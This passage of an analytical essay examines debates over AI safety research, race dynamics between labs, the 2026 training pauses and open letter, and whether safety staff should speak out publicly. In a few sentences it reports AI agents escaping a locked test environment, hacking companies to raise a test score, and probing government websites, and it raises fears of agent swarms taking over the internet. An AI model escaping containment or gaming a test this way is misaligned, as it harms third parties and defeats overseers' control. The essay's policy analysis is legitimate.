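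AE Studio recruited nearly all its respondents through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, so the sample may not represent the field. The mistaken prediction is still interesting, because researchers who wrongly think their colleagues disapprove of dual-use work may keep quiet about their own. More than 60% of respondents supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. AE Studio attributed their acceptance of dual-use work to a belief that capabilities research was already moving so fast that alignment research would add little to it.

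The statements were easy to reject, however, because almost any useful research has *some* chance of advancing capabilities, and two goals can be compatible even if a particular project harms one more than it helps the other. A researcher could reject both and still think much current dual-use work is a mistake.

### Soares's argument about time

Nate Soares of MIRI thinks research can be sorted into safety and capabilities. Some people recommend work that serves both goals, and *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* lists such projects for capabilities researchers. A common defence is that a project does good overall because it advances alignment more than capabilities. This appeals to differential technological development, the idea of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Soares replied that in most such cases the research does more harm than good, even if it does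 advance alignment more.

Soares argued that some work can't be hurried by adding people. A thousand researchers can test a thousand models at the same time, but some steps have to be done in order, because nobody can start the second until somebody understands the first. He called this serial work and expected alignment to need a lot of it. He pointed to theories such as Einstein's general relativity, which he thought needed somebody to spend years rebuilding the basic concepts. Sometimes a field has to wait for a new generation, trained on the old concepts, to replace them with better ones.

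Suppose that alignment needs ten years of steps that must be done in sequence, and that dangerous AI is ten years away. Researchers finish just in time. Now suppose that a team does some work that saves one of those years but brings dangerous AI two years nearer. That leaves nine years of steps and only eight years to do them, so the world is a year short even though the team advanced alignment. This is true even if the team also did a huge amount of work that could have been divided among many researchers. In Soares's own example, AGI is 26 years away, and bringing it two years nearer is fatal even if humanity gets 900 researcher-years of such divisible work in return.

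The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends on the numbers. Work of this kind does good if it saves more serial time than it uses up, and nobody has measured either quantity. If RLHF and ChatGPT together brought AGI one to four weeks nearer, as the participant on LessWrong guessed, then RLHF would have done good by saving alignment researchers just over a month of serial steps. Soares's conclusion is much more plausible if the speed-up is measured in years. It also requires alignment to have a long chain of serial steps, which people who expect many small experiments to solve it will dispute.

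One of Soares's readers added that estimates this vague let researchers reach any conclusion, and that most will conclude that their own work does good. Soares was more positive about certain theoretical work, including some that might advance capabilities, provided the researchers didn't publish results likely to bring AGI much nearer. He too sorted research by how much serial work a project does and who gets to see it, rather than by its label.

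### When safety research needs stronger models

Soares had also imagined a conscientious capabilities researcher who says that alignment is hard partly because there is no advanced AI to study, and that building one and stopping at the brink will make it easier. Soares answered that little time would be left at the brink, since other teams would be close behind, researchers tend to publish what they find, and people are bad at keeping computer systems secure. He said more scientists would certainly join in by then, but they couldn't make up for the missing years.

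The frontier labs now make a stronger version of that researcher's claim, because they hope AI will do much of the alignment research itself. OpenAI has long planned to build AI assistants for this purpose. In a September 2026 post, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that stronger models are needed to make later models safe. Anthropic has worked on automated alignment researchers.

AIs that do research could weaken Soares's argument. If they think much faster than people, they could get through sequential steps in months, and the ten years in the example might shrink to one. But they would have to be good at the conceptual work that Soares thinks is the bottleneck, not only at running many experiments. People would also have to trust the results. One participant in the RLHF discussion said they would trust an AI less the more advanced it was, and pointed out that a machine for generating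 and checking ideas would also be useful to reckless people.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) answers a related argument for racing, that safety research depends on having frontier models. The paper accepts that models can help with safety research, but points out that if developers replace their models twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each one before a more dangerous model arrives. Competition also tempts labs to assign most of their researchers, both human and AI, to capabilities work.

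The labs' claim makes the labels "safety" and "capabilities" much less useful. If a stronger model is a tool for safety research, a lab can describe training it as safety work, and studying the training methods won't prove that description wrong. People would have to look at what the lab does after training the model, such as what share of the model's working time goes to safety research and how long the lab waits before training a more capable one.

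## Whether pressure hands the lead to less careful developers

People who oppose putting pressure on the labs often argue that less careful developers would take the lead. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asked whether his readers would prefer OpenAI to get superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook to get it in 2044, if a shaming campaign slowed the labs that cared about safety. He thought OpenAI would probably try whatever half-baked alignment measures researchers had by then, even if they took extra time and money. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Facebook's parent company Meta, had said that AI would be fine and that warning people about existential risk was "irresponsible". Government regulation could slow Facebook too, but American rules don't apply in China, so Alexander added the possibility that China would get superintelligence in 2048.

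He admitted that he had made up 2040 and 2044. He wrote that the real dates might be 2030 and 2060, and that thirty extra years might bring so much progress in alignment that even sceptics would pay attention. His argument therefore depends on how many years separate the developers.

### How long a delay costs the lead

A campaign that stopped the leading lab altogether would delay superintelligence, but a less careful developer would eventually build it. The length of the delay depends on how far behind that developer is. Most people who fear superintelligence would accept a delay of thirty years on those terms, but a delay of three months would achieve almost nothing.

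Most pressure would slow a lab rather than stop it. Suppose a lab is nine months ahead of a rival that never slows down. If the lab drops to half speed, it loses half a month of its lead every month, and the rival catches up after eighteen months. By then the lab has made only nine months' worth of progress, a delay of nine months. At a quarter of its old speed, the rival catches up after twelve months, and the delay is again nine months. However the slowdown is spread out, the rival overtakes the lab only if the total delay is longer than the lab's lead. Pressure that causes a shorter delay shrinks the lead but leaves the lab ahead.

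This assumes that the rival's speed doesn't depend on the leader's. A rival that learns from the leader's published work would slow down when the leader does, and Grace listed publishing less as one way a lab could slow others.

Estimates of the real gaps are much shorter than Alexander's. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a remark Grace quoted, guessed that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook would destroy the world perhaps a year later. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that American frontier companies were rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. StanislavKrym (2026) reproduced the passage on LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei's figures are an estimate, not a measurement, and he was using them to show how much his own company was giving up.

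If he is right, a lab can lose its lead quickly, but not necessarily to a careless company. A lab that is only a few months ahead of its American rivals may well lose its place to another of the three that Alexander counted as caring about safety. The race argument is stronger when pressure slows all the American labs by more than a year while Chinese developers carry on.

Grace doubted that other countries would always rush ahead. She listed valuable technologies that people had slowed for reasons of safety or ethics, including nuclear energy and human cloning. Countries barely pursue cloning, although as far as she knew they had never explicitly agreed not to. A scientist in China who edited babies' genes went to prison. She pointed out that if fear of China is all that keeps the United States from slowing down, China could propose that both countries slow down and expect the United States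 to agree. Her examples show that people don't always follow economic incentives, but few of the technologies she listed promise the military advantage that governments expect from AI.

### Grace's games

Grace thought people were too quick to call AI development an arms race, and she used simple games to show why. In her version of an ordinary arms race, two players each choose whether to build weapons. Building costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other has, which is worth 10. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither built. Grace then changed the rules so that building any weapons destroys everything. Nobody who understands that game would build, even with a rival.

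She thought few people were that pessimistic, so she combined the two games. If anyone builds, there is a probability *p* that both players lose 10, and otherwise the arms race goes on as before. A lone builder pays 1, gains 10 if the world survives and loses 10 if it doesn't, and so expects 9 − 20*p*. The payoffs for one player are:

| | If the other player builds | If the other player abstains |
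|---|---|---|
| **Build** | −1 − 10*p* | 9 − 20*p* |
| **Abstain** | −10 | 0 |

If the other player abstains, building is the better choice when 9 − 20*p* is more than 0, so when *p* is below 0.45. If the other player builds, building is the better choice when −1 − 10*p* is more than −10, so when *p* is below 0.9. Both players therefore build if the danger is below 45%, and neither builds if it is above 90%. Between those figures, each wants to do whatever the other does.

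Grace worked through the case where the danger, *p*, is 50%. Two builders expect to lose 6 each, while two players who abstain lose nothing. Each would rather abstain if the other does, but will build if it expects the other to build. Mistrust alone can therefore lead them into a race, and reassurance could get them out of it. If the danger were 10%, two builders would still expect to lose 2 each, but a player who knew the other would abstain would do best by building. Reassurance wouldn't be enough, so they would need a law or a treaty that punished building.

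Many AI researchers put the chance of extinction at 5–10%, and at that level these payoffs would favor racing. But Grace warned that she had invented the numbers and that the loss from extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of the research. If the loss is 100 instead of 10, building alone is worthwhile only when the danger is below about 8%. If it is 1,000, the limit is below 1%.

The other threshold stays at 90% however bad extinction is, because under the game's assumptions a player who faces a builder runs the same risk of extinction whether or not it joins in. This makes the race argument persuasive to people who are sure a rival will build anyway. But a second builder may add to the danger by making both hurry. Suppose extinction costs 100 and a single builder creates a 10% risk. A player who abstains expects to lose 19. A player who joins in expects to lose more than that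 if two builders raise the risk above 18%. So somebody who thinks racing makes accidents much more likely has reason to stay out, even if the rival builds.

These games treat both players as equally careful, so they leave out a difference that is important to Alexander's argument. They also ignore the alignment research that people could do during a delay. Grace's friends objected that a rival might be less likely to use anyone's safety research, and might use its power foolishly even if its AI did what the rival wanted. Grace then built a more complicated model in a spreadsheet.

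### When safety work helps the rival

In this model, each player divides its effort between safety and capabilities. A player who works more on capabilities is more likely to build AGI first. Each player's safety depends on its own safety work plus a fraction of the other's.

Grace gave an example in which most people's instinct would be to race. An unaligned AGI has a 7% chance of causing doom and a 7% chance of locking the world into something mediocre. The rival puts everything into capabilities. If the rival succeeds in aligning its AGI, it has a 5% chance of wasting the result, while the careful player would always use it well. The careful player has a 50% chance of winning if it ignores safety and no chance if it works only on safety. Half of its safety work helps the rival. Even so, its best choice in the model is to put everything into safety.

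A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Count utopia as a success and everything else as a failure, and assume that half the safety work removes half the danger. If both players race, there is a 14% chance of failure whoever wins. The rival wins half the time and wastes 5% of its successes, which leaves about an 84% chance of utopia. If the careful player works only on safety, the rival always wins, but that 14% risk falls to 7%, and the chance of utopia rises to about 88% even after the rival's waste.

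In this rough version, racing beats a full commitment to safety only if less than about 16% of the safety work helps the rival. In practice, that share depends on the kind of work. RLHF spread across the industry because it was useful, and anyone can read a published alignment method. Better security for a company's own models does little to make other companies' models safer, though it may stop a careless developer from stealing a powerful model. Grace said that her models probably weren't very good, and claimed only that small changes in plausible numbers could determine whether a developer should go faster or slower.

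### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company dropped that promise in February 2026 and would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. The condition makes sense for a company that wants to stay in front, because it can delay only as long as its lead lasts. But if Amodei is right that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, Anthropic will seldom have enough of a lead to pause for long.

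In June it became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A sceptical blogger argued in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* that a company that pledges to slow down only if every rival does will never have to keep its pledge, because at least one rival will always refuse. The pledge was still worth something if the companies were in the middle range of Grace's game, where a player who learns that the other is willing to stop has reason to stop too.

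Anthropic had also held back a model on its own. On 7 April it revealed that its unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had withheld Mythos from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is an example of a company losing some of its lead through caution, though the only estimate of the loss is the company's own. Withholding a model from customers also differs from not training it, because the company can still use the model itself.

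### The July letter

On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced the company to pause its training.

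A week later, employees of the leading labs published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. Society might need to buy time, they argued, but every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing the frontier of automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down immediately.

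More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, according to Nolan's (2026) Fortune article *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Many of them did capabilities work. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. A copy of the list posted on the first day by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier* includes at least five OpenAI employees whose job titles mention pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. One of them, David Clyde, wrote that he was afraid of every path he could see that didn't include a negotiated slowdown in the near future.

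James Betker, another capabilities researcher, wrote in *We Should Slow Down* that he had missed the chance to sign because he was on vacation, but was "categorically in favor". He worried that the two companies behind the technology had to pay off their debts and justify their valuations, and saw no way for them to slow down except through government. He also praised companies that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because he did not want two companies to control access to AI. His position shows how difficult the problem is, because a government can slow two companies much more easily than it can slow everyone who has downloaded a model.

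OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog about AI, quotes their endorsements and a count of signatures taken on the evening of 28 July. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind lab, though these percentages rely on rough staff numbers from LinkedIn. Mowshowitz also notes that hardly anyone from Elon Musk's xAI seemed to have signed. This fits Alexander's prediction that pressure would be felt most at the companies that had made safety part of their culture, so if employees push their own employers to slow down, Anthropic will feel it most.

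The signers had tried to avoid that problem by asking for something that would apply to everybody. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helped establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer, hoped coordination would become possible once people at labs in China and the United States could see that the others also wanted to slow down. Two players in the middle of Grace's game need to learn the same thing about each other. But the signers could not commit their companies to anything, and few of them were in China.

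Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording, according to Axios, so it was not entirely a protest from below. Nate Soares of MIRI thought the wording was too soft. He compared it to a joint statement by engineers who disagree about whether a bridge has a small or a very large chance of collapsing, which opens by saying that the bridge could create dramatically better commutes. Mowshowitz thought the soft wording was necessary to get so many senior people to sign.

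### The pauses that followed

OpenAI paused training after incidents it had caused itself, and any company might have stopped to fix them, whatever activists thought of it. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that in August it stopped, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release, and held back its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed US government websites, and that it would resume only when it was confident in its extra safeguards. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks over the summer, so at least one rival slowed down as well.

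In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons why companies should slow the rate at which they improve their models. First, he wrote, AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, the Hugging Face incident had persuaded him that a similar swarm of more capable agents could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He wrote that each company should act as if the incident had happened to it.

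He rejected the idea that he should have listened to the people who wanted a pause in 2023. He thought the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones, and he compared a pause then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought an extra year or two could be very useful now. Someone who agrees with Nate Soares that much of alignment research has to be done in sequence would reply that those earlier years were useful too.

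Amodei proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on standards and on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments then seek an agreement with countries such as China. He immediately committed Anthropic to giving evaluators that access. Within nine hours, the four biggest labs had all endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

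This is at least partly a case of rivals following, but endorsing a slower pace is much easier than slowing down. In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Huamani and Chan (2026) pointed out that the leading companies could in theory slow their models at any time, but that competition, profit and President Trump's opposition stood in the way. They also noted that OpenAI was postponing its stock market listing while it continued its safety efforts. The agreement came shortly after an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a warning about the danger, but Amodei gave the speed of progress and the incident as his reasons.

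Alexander had cast Meta as the careless rival. Zuckerberg suggested in September that the industry didn't need to slow down together, but said that Meta had delayed one of its own models, Muse, over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. Meta had not joined the agreement, though its chief scientist for AI and its director of alignment and risk had signed the July statement.

On 29 September the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House to "self-police". Amodei credited the administration with setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But eleven weeks after his essay, there were no new laws and no real enforcement, according to an Axios report reposted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

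### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted to improve its alignment work and protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The delay would last longer if he wasn't satisfied by January. He wrote that no incident had caused it.

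According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), small-scale research continued while Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by more than six weeks. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and similar work, mainly from teams such as pretraining and reinforcement learning, and was moving more than 100 others. It would also wait fourteen days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it to improve later models, though safety and security research could go ahead during the wait.

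The delay tests the race argument fairly directly, but on a small scale. Six weeks is about a quarter of a six-month lead over Chinese models, or an eighth of a twelve-month one. It is also shorter than the few months that Amodei thinks usually separate American companies. By his figures, Anthropic should lose only part of its position.

Outsiders cannot easily verify the delay. Tech Trenches objected that Anthropic was the only source for both the original date and the new one, and would decide for itself when the work was good enough. Anthropic had also mentioned a delay of more than a month in documents it filed on 26 October, before it sold shares to the public. The blogger thought the company probably had postponed something, because a false statement in those documents would carry legal risk. Anthropic released new versions of two of its models on 9 November, so the delay had not kept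 it from selling better products.

Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day it announced the delay in training its latest AI model, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story carried by WPXI. Part of the rise may have been unrelated to the delay, because a large share index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy its shares.

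The October filing shows that Anthropic had decided on a delay by late October, so an Axios report published shortly before Thanksgiving can't have caused it. Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Those employees' opinions may have caused the delay, but Amodei presented the decision as the company's own. There is even less evidence that shaming by outside campaigners was responsible.

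Rivals responded to the announcement with statements. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI should surpass people, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the British prime minister's call for a global pact on human control. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an attack on Amodei's plan by the partisan site Freedom Bunker. If that is correct, Google wasn't slowing its releases while Anthropic delayed its training. But Google must have trained those models before the delay could make any difference, so the releases don't show that Google gained from it.

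So far, the events of 2026 fit Alexander's account of who would slow down better than his account of who would benefit. Anthropic and OpenAI slowed most visibly, and Alexander had expected them to be among the companies most open to pressure. No careless developer has clearly taken the lead as a result, but a few weeks or months is too short for that to show, and nobody knows how the same companies would have done without the pauses. The companies also did not slow down much overall. METR's evaluators estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI was much of the reason.

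### Making everyone slow down

Amodei now wants Congress to impose limits on all the frontier companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The proposal would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor, and would let regulators block training. A law that applied to every American frontier lab would remove the advantage a lab gains by not slowing down when the others do.

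David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", because big labs can absorb costs that startups can't. Alexander had been willing to accept that in 2022. Ya Libnan adds safety advocates' usual reply that smaller models can also be dangerous, especially if people can download and alter them.

A national law still wouldn't bind Chinese developers. Amodei rejected a full pause partly because he didn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Yet in September he had hoped for an extra year or two, and he estimates that American companies lead China by only six to twelve months. If China didn't slow down as well, they would lose that lead before gaining the time he wanted. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, made a similar objection in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He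 thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, so it probably requires an agreement with China.

Amodei also hopes that careful companies can change their rivals by example, which he calls a "race to the top". When new recruits say they joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This would count against the race argument, because social pressure from people the companies want to hire could spread careful practices from one lab to others. The evidence is Amodei's account of his own company. He also admits that the method works best for a company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that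 Amodei asserts more than he argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. He sees the race argument as a reason to end a pause if negotiations fail, whereas Alexander used it as a reason not to start a campaign.

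## Whether safety staff change the labs or the labs change them

Many people who accept the race argument conclude that if a few companies are going to build advanced AI whatever campaigners do, careful people should work at those companies. There they can get computing power for alignment research, help write the policies for deciding when a model is safe to release, and argue for caution when a deadline is close. They might also influence their colleagues informally. One forum commenter guessed that capabilities researchers would take the danger more seriously if they ate lunch every day with somebody who worried about it than if they talked only to each other.

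Critics reply that the company gains more from the arrangement. Ellen argued that sincere safety staff are useful for safetywashing, because they make a lab look more careful than it is. Others worry that the staff's friends, salaries and savings may all come to depend on the company. Both sides can be right, since a researcher can win a real safeguard and also help the company recruit people who would otherwise have stayed away. They disagree about which effect is larger, and the labs publish little that would settle it.

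### A request to speak out

In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, a LessWrong post from September 2025, Bagiński and Buteau (2025) proposed a way to get the benefits of working inside a lab without giving it cover. They addressed people who join a lab to make it safer even though they think the race between labs is unacceptably likely to end in human extinction or loss of power. These people could stay, but they should say publicly that plan A is for everyone to agree not to build dangerous superintelligence, and that their work at the lab is a plan B in case that fails. Bagiński and Buteau also wanted staff to press their employers to let people say such things without punishment, and to tell the public if an employer refused. They asked everyone else in the community to praise people who joined a lab and spoke out, and to be "deeply skeptical" of those who joined without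 doing so.

Part of their case was that nobody will agree to stop without knowing that others want to stop too, and people can't know how many do if those others stay silent. They pointed out that the United States kept building nuclear weapons while Americans made clear they would prefer an agreement, and they thought lab staff could likewise race while asking for a treaty.

They also thought that speaking out would show sincerity because it requires some sacrifice. If employees stay silent, outsiders can't tell who joined to reduce the danger and who wanted an interesting job with a good salary. And they feared that a lab gradually narrows what its employees can do through compromises that each make sense at the time, until a person who arrived with large ambitions stays only because a worse replacement might take the job. They suggested that anyone thinking of joining ask how surprised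 they would be to find, years later, that they had stopped pushing for change.

Buteau added a dialogue based on private talks with friends at labs. In it, a friend won't publicly endorse an international agreement for fear of losing face with colleagues and perhaps losing their job. Buteau answers that a rule binding every company is better for the friend's employer than a voluntary restriction that binds only that employer. The friend accepts the logic but says their colleagues will react badly anyway.

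### Nanda's refusal and Soares's answer

Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that he would not do what the post asked. He did not think a ban was remotely feasible politically, and he expected governments to carry one out badly if they tried. If he campaigned for a policy, he would choose one more likely to happen. He also doubted that alignment was so hard that every current plan was doomed.

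His other reason was that he wanted to keep his influence. He thought such a statement would either go unnoticed and achieve nothing, or cause trouble that people at his lab would resent. He was less afraid of being fired than of senior managers coming to see safety researchers as "radical troublemakers" and becoming harder to persuade. He suspected this had already happened to some extent, because managers at other labs had watched several waves of safety staff leave OpenAI and its board try to remove Sam Altman. He asked readers not to assume corruption when disagreement could explain his silence.

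Nate Soares thought that silence from the labs misled policymakers. In his experience, they were unsure whether the race to superintelligence and the danger were real, partly because people at the labs hardly ever said that the world would be better off without the race. He saw a huge difference between a lab employee who says there is a lot of risk and one who says "please shut everyone down including me", and he had heard elected officials remark that the second message was missing. He wrote that employees who hide such views to keep influence, and leave outsiders to speak up, were not necessarily wrong, but their reasoning seemed "really sketchy" to him.

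Nanda answered that famous scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton already called the situation madness while lab chiefs did not, so a few more voices would change little. He thought that even if half of all lab safety staff spoke out, policymakers would see a divided field. He said he would be "pretty shocked" if more than 50 lab employees, out of thousands, were willing to say what Soares wanted. Soares thought a dozen respected people inside one lab might be enough to change what their colleagues felt able to say. Nanda liked the idea of changing a lab's internal culture, but recommended sharing memos and examples of alarming AI behaviour in company channels rather than making public statements. Soares agreed that this was probably better for a researcher without a public profile.

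They then argued about interviews. Nanda explained that press offices decide who may talk to journalists and often insist on editing podcasts. A researcher who embarrassed the company would probably lose permission, and one who kept giving interviews against instructions might be fired. He tried to say only true things and avoided topics where he couldn't say anything worthwhile. He admitted that people who took his interviews as his full opinion might draw the wrong conclusions, which he considered a real drawback but worth accepting.

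Soares had in mind something smaller, a friendly aside before the technical discussion to say that the researcher would prefer the world to stop. He thought a company that withdrew permission over that was using its researchers for "alignmentwashing", and he doubted that anyone could steer such a company from inside. He advised researchers who got a warning to contest it, so that the company would have to decide openly what it would allow. Nanda thought Soares was inferring too much from the actions of a press office. He saw large companies as incoherent and thought that the people who protect the brand do not choose training methods or make decisions in an emergency.

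The most important disagreement was about whether safety researchers give labs cover. Soares believed that labs use alignment research as a main excuse for continuing, so if every alignment researcher resigned in protest, policymakers would start to ask what was wrong. Nanda doubted that mass resignations would have much effect beyond the publicity. Much ordinary product work is about getting a model to do what people want, and a company could easily present the people who do it as its alignment staff. If he is right, a safety researcher gives a lab little cover that it couldn't get elsewhere, which helps his case for staying. But it also means that having safety staff is poor evidence that a lab is safe, and Nanda's silence does nothing to correct outsiders who rely on it.

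Another participant, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, used to agree with Nanda but now agreed with Soares. They had felt a "vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly while at OpenAI, even when they hardly cared whether they stayed. They thought most people in such companies paid more attention to each other's reactions than to the facts, so a few honest individuals could have a large effect. As evidence, they said that years of quiet influence in Washington had mattered little once ChatGPT changed the conversation. Someone replied that this was evidence for the power of a visible demonstration, since a product had changed minds, not anybody's courage.

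Less than a year later, more than 1,300 lab employees signed the July 2026 statement on pacing AI. That is far more than 50, but they asked for the means to slow down rather than a halt, so Nanda may still have been right about how many would go as far as Soares wanted. The statement is better evidence against his worry about influence, since OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. But employees who annoy their managers with a blunter demand could still lose influence.

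### Employees who answered in public

Several lab employees did state their views under the post. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that racing to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to keep it from killing everyone "seems really bad", and that he wished people could coordinate not to. Nanda pointed out that someone could agree and still oppose any actual ban, for example because they expected researchers to solve alignment in time. Another researcher supported some form of global ban or pause and called the current way of developing AI "completely insane". Soares noted that Evan Hubinger could apparently say such things and keep his job at Anthropic.

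Capabilities staff also replied. One, at Anthropic, was about 70% confident that a moratorium of a few decades on AI progress would be a substantial improvement. They thought their own work was good on balance because it gave Anthropic more influence, but counted the speed-up as a downside, and said they would probably quit if large numbers of people at other labs felt the same. They regularly said so at work and found that it did them little social harm. An OpenAI employee who was happy to speed up AI opposed a pause, partly because computing power would accumulate in the meantime, but would support banning dangerous superintelligence in advance. Another commenter disagreed with much of the post but thought it important for OpenAI to let Gao speak his mind.

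These replies show that some people at two labs could speak without immediate trouble. They can't show how many others kept quiet out of fear.

### The departures from OpenAI

People at OpenAI had stronger reasons for fear before 2024. Co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the superalignment team, which Raemon said never got the computing power OpenAI had promised it. Both resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to products. He moved to Anthropic to continue similar work.

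OpenAI's Superalignment team is the hardest case for people who believe in influence from inside. It had a public promise and a founder leading it, and by Leike's account it still couldn't get what it needed. His move to Anthropic suggests that staff have some limited influence, since a lab that treats them badly can lose them to a competitor, but OpenAI kept releasing better models after he left.

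Within days the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise in writing never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance there, refused to sign even though he expected it to cost him his shares. Altman apologised, and OpenAI told former employees that it would not hold them to the terms. Anthropic has faced a similar complaint. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, explaining his decision to work there, listed secret non-disparagement agreements among the controversies the safety community had raised about the company.

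In this case, the contracts did exchange pay for silence. The terms were also secret, so outsiders could not tell whether a former employee had no complaints or had promised not to make them. It is harder to know how much criticism the agreements prevented, since several people who left around that time were outspoken. In a later forum discussion, one participant named Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Richard Ngo, Steven Adler and Miles Brundage, and said that almost all the recent leavers had gone with a big public message. Another replied that Ngo and Brundage had not given the company's safety policies as their reasons for resigning.

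OpenAI has since dropped the terms, and many of its employees signed the July statement under their own names. But the person who described the "miasma of fear" said that, looking back, there were often no concrete threats behind it, so dropping the terms won't necessarily end the fear.

### Coxon, Hubinger and Marks

By September 2026, researchers could severely criticize a lab while still working there. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that month, had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, so he was not one of its safety specialists. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that Coxon thought neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake. Anthropic's staff understood it, he wrote, but were "locked in a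 race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. He urged other researchers to consider demanding different conditions instead of continuing on the grounds that the technology was coming anyway.

Two people still at Anthropic then publicly supported parts of what he had said. Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, agreed with him about the danger and added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team and said he was speaking only for himself, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned and that researchers had only methods that could "nudge" AI systems towards better behaviour. He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

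After this, it is hard to believe that Anthropic's pay had bought the silence of its senior safety staff. They contradicted any impression that the problem was under control while the company was preparing to go public. But what they said fits a different version of the critics' case. Coxon describes staff who keep going because they trust their own company more than its rivals, and a person can sincerely believe that without being paid to. The belief also lets them admit almost anything about the danger without concluding that they should stop. Admitting the danger may even strengthen the company's reputation for honesty, though that is a poor reason to wish they had kept quiet.

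Their statements also don't show that they had power over what Anthropic built. For that, one has to look at decisions.

### What staff have changed

Outsiders seldom learn who inside a company delayed a model or why. Nolan wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic paused training partly in response to the growing concern behind the July letter. But the companies also had to investigate their models' hacking incidents, which would have given them a reason to pause even without employee complaints. On 28 August, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable publicly released model.

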